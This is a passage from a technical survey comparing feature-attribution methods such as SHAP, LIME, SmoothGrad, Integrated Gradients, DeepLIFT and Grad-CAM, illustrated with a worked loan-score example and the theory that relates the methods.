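The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so thirty variables have more than a billion subsets. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten variables. Each subset may also need many runs of the model. If the value function averages over 100 background examples, evaluating 1,000 subsets takes 100,000 runs.

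KernelSHAP therefore samples subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and fits the equation to the sample. It still imposes the two exact conditions, so the attributions always add up correctly, even if the sample is poor.

The loan score shows how this can mislead. Suppose the sample contains only two subsets, tenure alone (worth 0) and income alone (worth 1). The equation fits both perfectly with 0 for tenure and 1 for income. The total must still be 7, so savings gets the remaining 6 points, although it is never worth more than 4. Checking only the sum would not reveal this error.

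A simple remedy is to pair every sampled subset with its complement, all the other variables. In the example, the complements are savings with income (worth 5) and savings with tenure (worth 4), and the regression on the resulting four subsets returns exactly (4, 1, 2). Each pair includes one case where a variable is added first and one where it is added last. When variables interact only two at a time, the average of the variable's contributions in these two cases is its Shapley value.

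Covert and Lee (2020) proposed this pairing in *Improving KernelSHAP* and made the first careful study of the method's error. They proved that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but could not prove that the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average at any sample size. So they derived a provably unbiased version and ran both versions 250 times each on a prediction from a census income dataset. Random variation between runs caused nearly all of the error in both. The original had almost no bias and varied much less, so they recommend it despite the missing proof.

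The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as it does for LIME. Covert and Lee proved this for the unbiased version and observed it in experiments with the original. Pairing reduces the number of samples needed. To reach the same accuracy on 100 predictions from each of four datasets, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples without pairing as with it, and about 9 times as many on average. The unbiased version without pairing needed at least 90 times as many.

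Covert and Lee also added a rule for when to stop sampling. Their method estimates the standard deviation of each attribution as samples accumulate, and stops when the largest one is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The same estimates provide confidence intervals, which KernelSHAP had not offered. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a small difference between two variables' attributions is real or comes from sampling error.

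Later work has mostly tried to improve accuracy with the same number of model runs. Leverage SHAP, introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), changes the sampling probabilities to favour subsets with high leverage, a measure of how much unique information a subset's row contributes to the regression. The number of subsets it needs for a guaranteed accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. In the paper's tests, it was more accurate than the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software.

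*PolySHAP* (2026) instead adds terms for interactions between variables to the equation and calculates the Shapley values from the fitted result. The estimates still converge to the true values, and in the paper's experiments they were more accurate than those from KernelSHAP or from sampling random orders. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes all of these methods as fitting a simple substitute whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute. The paper suggests that methods guaranteed to be right when every subset is sampled also tend to do better with realistic samples, which cover only a tiny fraction of the subsets.

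*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) draws subsets without repeats, but its results were only about as good as those of the existing R package shapr, which can draw the same subset repeatedly. How much sampling is needed also depends on the model. If the value function is a sum of separate effects, the estimate is exact once the sample has enough different subsets to determine the coefficients, according to *Shapley Values* (2025). Models with strong interactions are more difficult, and they are also the ones people most need explained.

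### Faster methods for trees and neural networks

KernelSHAP, like LIME, uses only a model's inputs and outputs. An analyst who can look inside the model can often calculate Shapley values more efficiently. For a linear model with independent variables, no sampling is needed, because each Shapley value is the variable's weight multiplied by the difference between the variable's current value and its average.

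Decision trees also allow an exact calculation. A tree sends an input down a path of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Only the variables tested along that path determine whether an input can reach the leaf. If a path tests only savings and income, only the four subsets of those two variables matter for its leaf, even if the data has fifty other columns. Most of the subsets that KernelSHAP would treat separately are therefore equivalent for that leaf.

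*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which makes use of this. It goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach each leaf. The output of a random forest or a boosted ensemble is a sum or average over trees, so by linearity the attributions for the trees can be combined in the same way.

The running time is on the order of T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree, and D is the greatest depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, this is about 2.3 million steps. With many variables, that is a tiny fraction of the number of subsets, and there is no sampling error.

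"Exact" here means exact for a particular value function. When a tree tests an absent variable, the 2018 algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. A later version averages over background data instead, as *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes. The two versions can give different attributions for the same tree.

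Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the network, layer by layer. DeepSHAP uses simple formulas to calculate Shapley values for small components of the network, then multiplies them together as the chain rule multiplies slopes. Later versions repeat this for many background inputs and average the results, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the method to chains of different models, such as a neural network whose output feeds into a set of trees.

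The chain rule is exact for slopes but only approximate for Shapley values, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepSHAP's results as biased estimates. KernelSHAP's error shrinks as the sample grows, but more computing does not remove DeepSHAP's bias. A user who needs accurate Shapley values for a network may therefore still have to use sampling.

### The evidence offered in 2017

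Lundberg and Lee supported their theorems with three sets of experiments. They are small by present standards, but many later papers cite them.

The first experiment compared the efficiency of KernelSHAP, LIME and an older method that samples orders of the inputs. It used two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. Over 200 repeated estimates at each sample size, KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the older method to reach the same accuracy. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

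The second compared the methods with human judgement. Participants recruited online read about a simple scoring rule and divided the credit for the result. In one task, 30 people considered a patient with both a fever and a cough. The sickness score was 2 for both symptoms, 5 for only one and 0 for neither. In the other, 52 people considered three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. The Shapley values are 1 point for each symptom in the first task, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men in the second. Lundberg and Lee report that the most common human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

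This is modest evidence, because the comparison used only the most common answer and the participants knew the complete rule, which users of a real model do not. The result also depends on the question asked. In the sickness example, removing either symptom from this patient raises the score from 2 to 5, so a LIME equation fitted only to the nearest inputs would give each symptom −3. That accurately describes what happens close to the patient. But the participants had to divide up the total of 2, the task Shapley values were designed for, so it is not surprising that SHAP came closer.

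In the third experiment, Lundberg and Lee tried to make a network that recognises handwritten digits read an 8 as a 3. They used attributions to choose which pixels to erase, up to 20% of the pixels in each of 20 images. Erasing pixels chosen with SHAP, or with a version of DeepLIFT revised to be closer to Shapley values, changed the network's output more than erasing those chosen with the original DeepLIFT. They took this as support for better estimates of Shapley values, though the experiment covered only one network and one pair of digits.

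### What the axioms leave open

Supporters of SHAP care more about the uniqueness result than the experiments. LIME provided no basis for giving tenure 1 point rather than 2. If a critic questions how SHAP divides the 7 points, a SHAP user can reply that any other division breaks an axiom, and ask which axiom the critic would give up. They can then debate a short list of principles instead of the numbers, without knowing anything about the model.

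Some papers criticize these axioms. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that they are often too restrictive for explaining models, and proposes a version of Shapley values that lets analysts use what they know about cause and effect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* accepts that linearity suits models that add up separate effects but questions its use for other models.

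A more immediate objection, made by Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, is that the axioms determine how to divide the credit only after someone has chosen the value function v(S). In an economic game, the game determines what each group of players earns, but for a model the analyst has to decide what v(S) means. They list several approaches from the literature that all produce Shapley values but can give very different results for the same prediction, which in their view makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

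The loan score shows how Shapley values depend on the reference. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has the same income of 1 but average savings and tenure. The reference score is now 1, so there are 6 points to divide. Savings gets 4, tenure gets 2 and income gets 0. With the original reference, income was worth twice as much as tenure. Both sets of numbers are Shapley values and satisfy every axiom.

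The axioms also guarantee less than they seem to, because they apply to the value function, not directly to the model. The null player axiom gives 0 to a variable that never changes v. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output among inputs that share the known values. Under this definition, a variable the model ignores can still change v if it is correlated with one the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi construct an example in which such a variable gets half the credit.

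The theorem settles how to divide the credit for a given value function, and LIME has no comparable result, so "meaningless" is too strong. Lundberg and Lee also state the theorem only for a given way of representing absent variables. But it removes only one of LIME's two main choices, the kernel width. An analyst who uses SHAP still has to choose what replaces a masked variable, which Sarpong and Commey consider often the most consequential decision in the calculation.

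## The case for gradients: saliency maps and later methods

Anyone who uses LIME or SHAP has to decide what replaces a masked variable. The plain gradient doesn't require this decision because it is computed at the actual input. It also requires no sampling or equation fitting, so two people who compute it for the same model and input get the same numbers.

Computing the gradient also takes little computation. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a slope that is easy to calculate. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, starts at the output and combines these slopes while working back towards the input. One backward pass gives the slope for every input variable, whether there are ten or a million. Masking, by contrast, gets slower as variables are added. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a 100 × 100 pixel image, where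 following just one of the orders in the Shapley average takes 10,000 runs of the model. They also suspect that some half-masked inputs are so unlike the training data that the model's response to them distorts the explanation.

Gradient methods require access to the model's gradients, and those gradients have to be informative. A decision tree gives the same output across regions of its input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME and KernelSHAP don't need gradients.

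### The saliency map of 2013

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear image classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image I₀ it behaves almost as if it were:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

S is the score of the chosen class, I is the image written as a list of numbers, and b is a constant. The equation resembles LIME's, except that backpropagation calculates the weights directly instead of estimating them from samples. Making the heatmap takes four steps:

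1. Run the network on the image and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score. Simonyan and colleagues work with the raw score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.
2. Backpropagate from that score to the image. This gives one slope for each number in the image, so a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue.
3. Ignore the signs and keep the largest of the three slopes for each pixel.
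4. Put these values back in the positions of their pixels and display them as brightness.

Ignoring the signs of the gradients makes sense for photographs. In an example from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), brightening the pixels of a ball lowers the score for "ball" if the ball is dark on a bright background and raises it if the ball is white on a dark one. The pixels matter in both cases. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset, the paper suggests keeping the sign. Ancona and colleagues object that a map without signs cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

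Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, then used a colour segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, this method failed on 46.4% of test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but it was trained on images with the objects' locations marked, whereas Simonyan's network was trained only on class labels. The result shows that steep slopes tend to lie on the object. It is weaker evidence that the map shows what the network relied on, since a network can also use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly, for which their method also highlights part of the leaf.

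### Saturation

We can read the slopes of the loan score from its formula. Our applicant is on the flat part of the savings term, so the slope for savings is 0. The slope for tenure is 2 × income, which is 2, and the slope for income is 2 × tenure + 1, which is 3. The gradient is therefore (0, 2, 3). It assigns 0 to savings, even though savings has the largest Shapley value, 4 of the 7 points.

This problem is known as saturation. A variable has already had its full effect, so a small change to it makes no difference. Saturation is common in neural networks, many of which consist largely of units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The savings term, 4 × min(savings, 1), equals 4 × (1 − ReLU(1 − savings)), so a network with a single ReLU could compute it. For the applicant, that ReLU outputs 0 and the gradient through it is also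 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that in practice saturation causes gradients to highlight irrelevant features.

LIME can also have this problem. They point out that its samples may not reach beyond the flat part of the function. If all the samples had savings between 1.5 and 2.5, savings would get a coefficient of about 0.

An early remedy was to multiply each slope by the variable's value, the conversion that works for linear models. For the applicant, this gives 0 × 2, 2 × 1 and 3 × 1, which is (0, 2, 3) again. The total is 5 instead of 7 because the 4 points from savings are missing and the 2 points from the interaction are counted twice, once for tenure and once for income.

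Ancona and colleagues trace gradient times input to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and say that it was originally meant to make heatmaps sharper. Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. A black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the gradient has none. Any pixel with a value of 0 also gets a score of 0, so if 0 stands for black, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

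### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient heatmaps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the speckles might be accurate, since scattered pixels could matter to the network. But they suspect that the speckles appear because the gradients fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. To check, they gradually altered a photograph of a gazelle, by too little for a person to notice, and tracked the gradients for one pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradients changed considerably.

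SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient at (x + noise)

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The method therefore needs about 50 backward passes, and it again involves random sampling.

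For the loan applicant, suppose σ is 1. Savings then fall below 1 in about 16% of the noisy copies. The slope for savings is 4 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so it averages about 0.63. The slopes for tenure and income still average 2 and 3, because the noise raises them as often as it lowers them. The result is (0.63, 2, 3).

Savings no longer score zero, but their score depends on the noise. It would be 0.09 with σ at 0.5 and 1.23 with σ at 2. The score stays below 2 for any σ, because at most half of the copies can fall on the steep side. σ is thus a setting much like LIME's kernel width, and SmoothGrad's result is still an average slope, not a share of the 7 points.

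The evidence for SmoothGrad in the 2017 paper is visual. Across 200 random images, its maps consistently looked more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, but the paper acknowledges that there was no ground truth to compare them with. A map that looks better to people may just be closer to what they expect. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also points out that the noise SmoothGrad adds can push values outside the range of valid inputs, for example by making a pixel brighter than white. It calculates that samples with such values add noise of their own to almost every SmoothGrad map.

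### Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad averages slopes in every direction around the input. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight line from a reference to the input, then multiplies each average by the distance that the variable has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the reference, and α is the fraction of the line covered so far. The integral is the average slope for variable i along the line.

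For the loan score, the line runs from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1). At a fraction α of the way along it, savings are 2α, and tenure and income are both α.

- **Savings:** the slope is 4 until savings reach 1, halfway along, and 0 after that. The average is 2. Savings move by 2, so they get 2 × 2 = 4.
- **Tenure:** the slope is 2 × income = 2α, which averages 1. Tenure moves by 1 and gets 1.
- **Income:** the slope is 2α + 1, which averages 2. Income moves by 1 and gets 2.

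The attributions are (4, 1, 2), which add up to 7. Their sum always equals the output minus the reference output, because over each very short stretch of the line, the output changes by the sum of each variable's slope times its movement, and these small changes add up to the whole change. This property is called completeness. It solves the problem of saturation, since the line crosses the steep part of the function before it reaches the flat part.

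In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise checking the attributions' total and adding steps if it is off. With 20 steps, the attributions for the loan score are (3.6, 1.05, 2.05) if the software treats the slope as 0 at the corner, where savings equal 1. They add up to 6.7, about 4% too low. Checking the total is more informative here than for KernelSHAP, which forces its attributions to add up even when the sample is poor.

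These attributions equal the Shapley values only because the loan score is so simple. If the formula contained tenure² × income instead of tenure × income, Integrated Gradients would give tenure two thirds of the interaction, while the Shapley value would still split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a case where the methods differ more, a function that returns the smaller of two variables. The reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to the first variable, because it is always the smaller one along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley values are ½ each, because neither variable can raise the output alone. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

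They also used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In another network, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. Such discoveries are good evidence that the method is useful, since the researchers could confirm the first by inspecting the architecture, but they don't show that the exact attributions are right.

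### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Two other methods deal with the problem inside the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents DeepLIFT, stresses that the signal can get through even where the gradient is zero, and that the method needs only one backward pass.

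Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can both run as ordinary backpropagation with another slope in place of each unit's derivative. DeepLIFT uses the unit's average slope between its reference value and its actual value. The output of the ReLU in the savings term falls from 1 at the reference to 0 for the applicant, so its average slope is not zero, and savings get their full 4 points. The common version of relevance propagation uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input. In a network with only ReLUs, this makes it equivalent to gradient times input, so savings would still get 0.

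In their experiments, DeepLIFT's scores were usually close to those of Integrated Gradients and took much less computation. DeepLIFT fails when a network multiplies units together. On the loan score, its modified backpropagation gives (4, 2, 3), which adds up to 9 because tenure and income each get the full 2 points from their product. The researchers saw the same kind of failure in LSTMs, an older type of language network that uses multiplication to control what it remembers, and advise against using this version of DeepLIFT on them.

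### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for their method from axioms, as Lundberg and Lee do for SHAP. The first axiom is sensitivity, a term they use in a special sense. The plain gradient fails this axiom on flat stretches, such as the one in the savings term.

The second is implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions must also be the same, however differently the networks are built. The paper's example uses these two:

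f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), both output 1, and at the reference (0, 0), both output 0. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for each. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g, because its result depends on the values inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this undesirable, since training could produce either version by chance. Their objection is strong if an explanation is meant to describe what a model does, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output.

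They then argue that Integrated Gradients is the natural choice among methods that satisfy the axioms, based on two claims, neither of which holds as stated. The first is that only path methods, which add up slopes along a route from the reference to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the null player axiom. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) contains counterexamples. The second is that the straight line is the only route that always treats interchangeable variables alike. Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples to this in 2021. Some routes are straight when two variables have equal values, which is the only case the symmetry condition covers, and bend otherwise.

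Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair the argument. They prove that each of four sets of conditions leaves Integrated Gradients as the only possible method:

- **Symmetry and scale.** This result covers methods that use a single path along which no variable ever turns back. The method must treat interchangeable variables alike, and changing a variable's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions.
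- **Proportionality.** If the output depends only on the sum of the variables, each variable's credit must be proportional to its size. The other conditions are linearity, completeness, the same rule about units, and a rule that no variable gets a negative score if the output never falls on the way from the reference to the input.
- **Symmetric monotonicity.** If the output rises at least as steeply with one variable as with another everywhere between the reference and the input, the first must get at least as much credit per unit of change. This comes with completeness, linearity and the null player axiom.
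- **Products of powers.** In a product such as x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, credit must be proportional to the exponents. A continuity condition extends this rule to smooth functions that sums of such products can approximate.

The method differs from SHAP most clearly in the last condition. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 in that product, while the Shapley value gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the even split naive, but they admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. Their doubt seems right. Their theorems give Integrated Gradients a defence as rigorous as the one for Shapley values, so we cannot choose between the two on axioms alone.

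### Grad-CAM

All the methods so far score individual pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argue that pixel maps barely change with the class being explained, which is a worse problem than noise. When they compared pixel maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two animals looked nearly identical.

Grad-CAM works with a layer inside the network instead. A convolutional network, the type designed for images, produces a stack of grids at each convolutional layer. Each grid, called a feature map, records where a certain pattern appears in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last of these layers, where the patterns are complex enough to represent parts of objects but the grids still preserve their positions. The method first computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages the slopes over each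 map to get the map's weight, then combines the maps:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ weightₖ × mapₖ)

The ReLU removes negative values, which probably belong to other classes. In the networks used, the result is a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

On VGG-16, a standard image network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM's maps failed to locate the object for the network's top prediction in 56.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% for boxes from Simonyan's gradient maps. Grad-CAM's maps also looked much like those made by covering parts of the image one at a time, but took a tiny fraction of the computation. However, they lack detail. A 14 × 14 map can show that the network responds to the cat, but not that it recognises a tiger cat by its stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply the map by a sharper one from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that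 discards negative values as it passes back through the network. Randomisation tests later raised doubts about guided backpropagation in particular.

### Text and language models

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Gradient methods give each of these numbers a score, and the analyst usually adds up the scores to get one per token. A model that writes text predicts one token at a time, so each token it produces needs its own explanation.

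Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a translation network in 2017. When the network translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the method attributed "morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and". The network was so nonlinear that they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Their reference was an embedding of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word. They defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

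Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention weights to determine how strongly each token draws on the others. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against treating such weights as an explanation in LSTMs with attention, because a token can also affect the output by other routes, and the gradient accounts for all of them. The warning applies to transformers too, since attention is only one part of each layer. Attention also multiplies activations (the values of units inside the network) by one another, so we can expect DeepLIFT to have trouble with these products unless its rules are adapted.

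Researchers have also applied Integrated Gradients between the layers of a network, to work out how much of one activation comes from each activation in an earlier layer. *Interpretability*, a forum post that defends the method, cites work from 2024 that uses it this way. The mathematics is the same, but the explanation is about the network's internal steps instead of the user's input.

### Which question each method answers

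Ancona and colleagues' distinction between sensitivity and contribution also divides the gradient methods. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, and SmoothGrad averages it over a neighbourhood of the input. Gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients estimate contribution. For our applicant, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the same scores as SHAP, a masking method, but ranks a different variable first than the plain gradient does. Whether a method uses gradients therefore doesn't reliably indicate what its scores mean. DeepLIFT even belongs to both families, since Lundberg and Lee point out that its scores fit the same additive equation as LIME's and SHAP's.

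The table lists what each method needs and what it returns. "Passes" are backward passes, and "runs" are ordinary runs of the model.

| Method | Access needed | Typical cost | Unit scored | Reference | Signed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | outputs | thousands of runs | any chosen variable | masking value | yes | no |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | hundreds of runs or more | any chosen variable | masking value or background data | yes | yes |
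| Gradient map | slopes | 1 pass | pixel or input number | none | usually not | no |
| Gradient × input | slopes | 1 pass | pixel or input number | zero, implicitly | yes | rarely |
| SmoothGrad | slopes | about 50 passes | pixel or input number | none | optional | no |
| Integrated Gradients | slopes | 20–300 passes | pixel or input number | one chosen input | yes | yes, with enough steps |
| Grad-CAM | slopes at an inner layer | 1 partial pass | cell of a coarse grid | none | positive only | no |
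| Relevance propagation | every layer | 1 pass | pixel or input number | zero, implicitly | yes | in some networks |
| DeepLIFT | every layer | 1 pass | pixel or input number | one chosen input | yes | unless units multiply |

The plain gradient takes the least computation and has the fewest settings, but it cannot explain where the applicant's 7 points came from. Integrated Gradients can, and the computation is still modest for a neural network. It needs a reference, so the analyst again has to decide what to compare the applicant with.

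## The case that both families are one procedure with different settings

For the loan applicant, Integrated Gradients and SHAP return the same attributions, although the first adds up slopes and the second masks variables. Some researchers think such matches occur because LIME, SHAP and most gradient methods follow the same procedure. In their view, each method takes some inputs to compare with the original and summarises the model's behaviour on them with one number per variable. The methods differ only in a few settings that are easy to specify. If these researchers are right, the same is true of feature attribution and saliency, and there is little point in asking which family is better.

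### A simple model, a neighbourhood and a loss

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods as local function approximation, which means fitting a simple function to a complicated one around a given input. The analyst chooses:

- a class of simple models, G, which contains weighted sums for all eight methods
- a neighbourhood, Z, which is a rule for drawing random inputs around the input x₀
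- a loss, ℓ, which measures how badly a simple model matches the real one at each of those inputs

The explanation g* is the member of G with the smallest average loss:

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

Here f is the real model, and ξ is random noise that turns x₀ into another input. Adding normally distributed noise moves every variable up or down. Multiplying each variable by 0 or 1 is the same as masking with a reference of 0.

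The eight methods use two kinds of loss. Squared error, used in LIME, compares the model's outputs with those of a weighted sum, while gradient matching compares their slopes. A weighted sum's slopes are its coefficients, which are the same everywhere, so minimizing the gradient-matching loss gives the constants closest to the model's varying slopes. If closeness is measured by squared distance, those constants are the mean slopes. With normal noise, this gives SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input.

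Integrated Gradients fits the same pattern if the switches in the structural model can take any value between 0 and 1. The procedure sets all three switches to the same random value and matches the slopes with respect to the switches. Turning a switch from 0 to 1 moves its variable from the reference to the input, so the mean slope for each switch equals that variable's Integrated Gradients attribution.

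The table lists the settings for all eight methods. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise to the real values instead of masking them. Occlusion masks one variable at a time and records the drop in output. The last column gives the results for the loan applicant, with a noise or kernel width of 1 where a method needs one.

| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What the fit matches | Savings, tenure, income |
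|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | input plus normal noise | outputs | 0.63, 2, 3 |
| SmoothGrad | input plus normal noise | slopes | 0.63, 2, 3 |
| Plain gradient | the same, with the noise shrinking to nothing | slopes | 0, 2, 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | points on the line from zero to the input | slopes | 4, 1, 2 |
| Gradient × input | the same line, shrinking to its end at the input | slopes | 0, 2, 3 |
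| LIME | masked copies, nearer ones weighted more | outputs | 4, 1.46, 2.46 |
| KernelSHAP | masked copies with Shapley weights | outputs | 4, 1, 2 |
| Occlusion | copies with one variable masked | changes in output | 4, 2, 3 |

C-LIME and LIME both fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs, but C-LIME gives savings 0.63 and LIME gives it 4. C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree on all three variables, although only SmoothGrad uses gradients. For this applicant, the neighbourhood affects the attributions more than whether the method uses gradients.

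### Why a linear fit and SmoothGrad agree

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree on average if they use the same normal noise. Besides replacing masks with noise, C-LIME gives every sample equal weight and doesn't limit the number of variables in the equation. The argument has four steps:

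1. Draw samples a = x + ξ, where the noise in each variable is independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Run the model on each sample.
2. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs by least squares. The noise in one variable is unrelated to the noise in the others, so each coefficient can be worked out separately. It is wᵢ = cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ², where the covariance measures how strongly the output and the variable rise and fall together.
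3. Rewrite the covariance. It is the average of f(a) × ξᵢ, or the integral of f(a) × ξᵢ × p(ξ), where p is the bell curve of the noise. The slope of the bell curve is −ξᵢ × p(ξ) / σ², so ξᵢ × p(ξ) equals −σ² times that slope. Integration by parts moves the slope from p to f, which gives cov(f(a), aᵢ) = σ² × (average slope of f in variable i). This result is Stein's lemma.
4. Divide by σ². The coefficient wᵢ is the average slope, which is SmoothGrad's score.

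This holds for the loan score. If u and v are the noise in the applicant's tenure and income, the interaction becomes 2 × (1 + u) × (1 + v) = 2 + 2u + 2v + 2uv. The last term is uncorrelated with u and v, so it doesn't affect the linear fit's coefficients. Tenure's coefficient is 2, and income's is 3 because its own term adds 1. The covariance between savings and the score is 0.63 when σ is 1, the same as SmoothGrad's average slope. Like SmoothGrad's score, the savings coefficient rises from 0 towards 2 as the neighbourhood widens.

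Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, which is too general because integration by parts does not work this way if the output jumps. Suppose the lender gave 4 points to everyone with savings of at least 1 and 0 to everyone else. The slope would be 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad would give our applicant's savings a score of 0. The linear fit would give them 0.97, because samples above the jump score higher than samples below it. Decision trees change their output only in jumps, so the equivalence doesn't extend to them. It holds for ReLU networks, whose outputs have corners but no jumps.

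Where the equivalence holds, a proof about one method also applies to the other. Agarwal and colleagues proved that if the model's slope never exceeds L, SmoothGrad's explanation changes by at most L/(2σ) per unit of distance between two inputs. C-LIME therefore has the same guarantee with enough samples. They describe this as the first proof of robustness for a variant of LIME.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

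Each method in the table suits its own neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can suit every neighbourhood unless the model is itself simple. Their theorem uses a distance d(f, G) between the real model f and the class G of simple models. Each model in G has a greatest loss over the whole input space, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these greatest losses, so it is 0 if f belongs to G.

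If an explanation's loss is at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, the theorem guarantees another neighbourhood of x₀ in which the explanation's greatest loss is at least d(f, G). The loss must be valid, meaning that it is zero only if the explanation and the model agree throughout the neighbourhood. The theorem makes no assumptions about the kind of model or data.

To prove this, we choose the input where the explanation fits worst. The loss there is at least d(f, G), by the definition of d(f, G). We then take the straight line from x₀ to that input as the second neighbourhood.

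With the plain gradient, the equation for our applicant is

g = 7 + 0 × (savings − 2) + 2 × (tenure − 1) + 3 × (income − 1)

This is almost perfect for people very similar to her. For someone with the same tenure and income but no savings, it predicts a score of 7 when the real score is 3.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood can be as large as necessary, so the explanation may fail only on inputs that never occur in practice. A single bad point is enough, because the theorem concerns the maximum loss, not the average. For the loan score with no limits on the inputs, d(f, G) is infinite because the difference between tenure × income and any weighted sum is unbounded, but a lender can't infer from this how large the error would be for realistic applicants. The proof doesn't use the explanation's accuracy in the first neighbourhood, so it applies equally to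 good and bad explanations.

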